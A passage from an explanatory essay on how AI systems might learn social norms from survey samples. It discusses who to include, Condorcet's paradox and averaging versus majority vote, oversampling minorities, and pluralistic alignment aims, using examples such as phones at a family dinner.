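- **Children.** About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, by Baum's figure. He suggests that leaving them out may matter little if their parents have a say, because parents care about their children's interests. This is less reassuring for a norm such as hugging a visiting aunt, where a parent may care more about not offending her.
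- **People in other countries.** An American company might use an assistant to write to customers in Vietnam. If its manners come from a perfect sample of Americans, the people who receive the messages have had no say in them. Baum describes a similar problem with a self-driving car that learns only from its passengers, although its speed and pollution affect everyone else.

Whether to measure what people do or what they think people should do is also unsettled. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would speed, while one that followed her views on how people should drive would save fuel. Similarly, far more Americans check their phones during meals than approve of doing so at a family dinner. A more representative sample would give more accurate measures of both behavior and views, but it would not show which one a system should use.

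The last choice is how to combine the answers. Suppose friends can divide a restaurant bill equally, pay for what each person ordered, or take turns paying for everyone. A third of the public prefers an equal split, then separate payment, then taking turns. Another third prefers separate payment, then taking turns, then an equal split. The final third prefers taking turns, then an equal split, then separate payment. Two-thirds of people then prefer an equal split to separate payment, two-thirds separate payment to taking turns, and two-thirds taking turns to an equal split. Every option loses to another, so even a survey of the whole population would find no clear winner. Baum describes the general form of this problem, known as Condorcet's paradox.

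Averaging people's ratings, which takes into account how strongly they feel, can give a different norm from a majority vote of the same sample. Suppose 60% of office workers find a colleague's strong perfume slightly acceptable (+1) and 40% find it very unacceptable (−2), perhaps because it gives them headaches. The majority label is "acceptable", but the average is −0.2, just on the unacceptable side.

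Even when people agree on norms, those norms can conflict. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* distinguishes combining people's views from combining moral considerations. Everyone might agree that lying is wrong and that hurting a friend's feelings is wrong, but someone still has to weigh one against the other when a friend asks about an ugly haircut.

### Should every group count in proportion?

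In YouGov's poll, 71% of adults found it unacceptable to look at a phone during a family dinner. This case is a useful test of the arguments for and against proportional samples.

One argument for a representative sample is that everyone affected by a decision deserves an equal say in it. Developers have no special right to make their own table manners the default for millions of users, and a representative sample would at least reduce their influence. But a family's rule about phones at dinner hardly affects the rest of the country, so the argument supports using a national sample to choose the default and asking the family about its own rule.

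Accuracy also requires counting each age group in proportion to its share of the population. A guest who wants to know how likely a typical American is to object needs a figure calculated this way. But if the hosts are over 65, the guest needs the answers of people that age, who are much less tolerant.

The argument about legitimacy is harder to assess. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes current methods for relying on either principles written by small groups in AI companies or simple majorities in small polls. A national sample would improve on both by including more kinds of people. But people who tell a pollster that phones at dinner are unacceptable haven't agreed to let a machine enforce their opinion. Respondents in an ordinary survey also don't control what researchers measure, how they combine conflicting views or when a rule becomes binding. *AI Alignment Breaks at the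 Edge* (2026) argues that legitimacy depends on whether affected communities have authority over these decisions.

There are good reasons to oversample a small group when a norm places a heavy burden on its members. Suppose 2% of adults need their phones at the table, for example to read live captions or check their blood sugar. A random sample of 1,000 adults would include about 20 of them, too few to learn much about their needs. If half of those 20 gave a certain answer, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. Recruiting 200 such people would reduce it to about 7 points.

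Researchers can oversample these people without giving them extra influence by weighting their answers back to 2% when estimating the public's view. Extra weight would be a poor solution because, even if all of them found phones acceptable, they would need nearly 40% of the total weight, about twenty times their share of the population, to turn the public's 19% acceptance into a majority. Their answers would be better used to add an exception to the rule. Many people who object to phones at dinner would probably accept someone reading captions, but the survey question gave them no way to say so.

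Some norms are best learned from the people who follow them. Many observant Jews don't use phones on the Sabbath, for example, so a guest at a Friday evening dinner would do better to ask people who keep it than to rely on a national sample, in which few people would keep the Sabbath and many would have to guess. A few knowledgeable informants could be enough to establish the custom. But they might overlook a burden on others, so their knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide every rule for the setting.

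The same dinner shows why a minority may need protection from the majority. If most Americans came to accept phones at dinner, an assistant trained on their view might tell a guest that using one is fine, and the guest would offend the hosts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that as AI systems gain power, they could override unrepresented minority views. In this case the assistant could simply follow the household's own custom.

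But someone has to decide which groups receive special treatment, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Unequal influence can also give more say to people who misuse it. Baum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. A vocal minority taught it to produce obscenities by interacting with it repeatedly, and Baum suggests that giving everyone an equal say might have worked better. Researchers can more easily defend departing from proportionality if they explain why they did so and also publish the proportional result.

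### Predicting, advising and acting

A system that only has to predict local expectations needs a sample of the people who hold them. The sample has to match the population's proportions if the system reports percentages, but a few good informants may be enough if it describes a shared custom. The data also has to be recent, because expectations change. A prediction can be useful even if the expectation it describes is morally wrong. A Roma traveller might want to know which restaurants are likely to treat her badly, and an accurate answer would not endorse the prejudice.

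*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating whose judgements count and how a model should respond when people disagree. It distinguishes three aims, which require different things from a sample.

| Aim | Response to a question about phones at dinner | What the sample needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each opinion as often as the public does | The right proportions |
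| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a chosen viewpoint, such as that of people over 65 | Enough people with each viewpoint |
| Overton pluralism | Sets out the range of reasonable opinions | Every reasonable opinion, in any proportion |

An adviser will often need the last of these, along with people's reasons and the exceptions they would allow. The adviser could tell an on-call nurse that most hosts dislike phones at dinner but will probably understand if she explains beforehand. A sample can supply most of that advice, but it cannot determine which opinions are reasonable.

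The system's role matters too. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system should meet the standards of the job it does, so one that mediates disputes should be fair and impartial. If a teenager and her grandfather are arguing about phones at dinner, a mediator shouldn't take the grandfather's side just because 71% of adults would. It could use the figure to explain why he is annoyed and still help them reach their own agreement.

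Acting on norms is more demanding because a system can't always leave a disagreement open. An assistant that silences calls during dinner must either let the hospital's call through to the nurse or block it. That choice also affects her patients, who aren't at the dinner and wouldn't be included in a survey about table manners. Someone must also be responsible for the rule, and Talat and colleagues point out that crowd workers have no control over how a model uses their past judgements. They suggest building in specific safeguards instead of moral reasoning, much as carmakers fit seat belts. For example, the nurse's phone could let through every call from the hospital, whatever the public thinks of phones at dinner.
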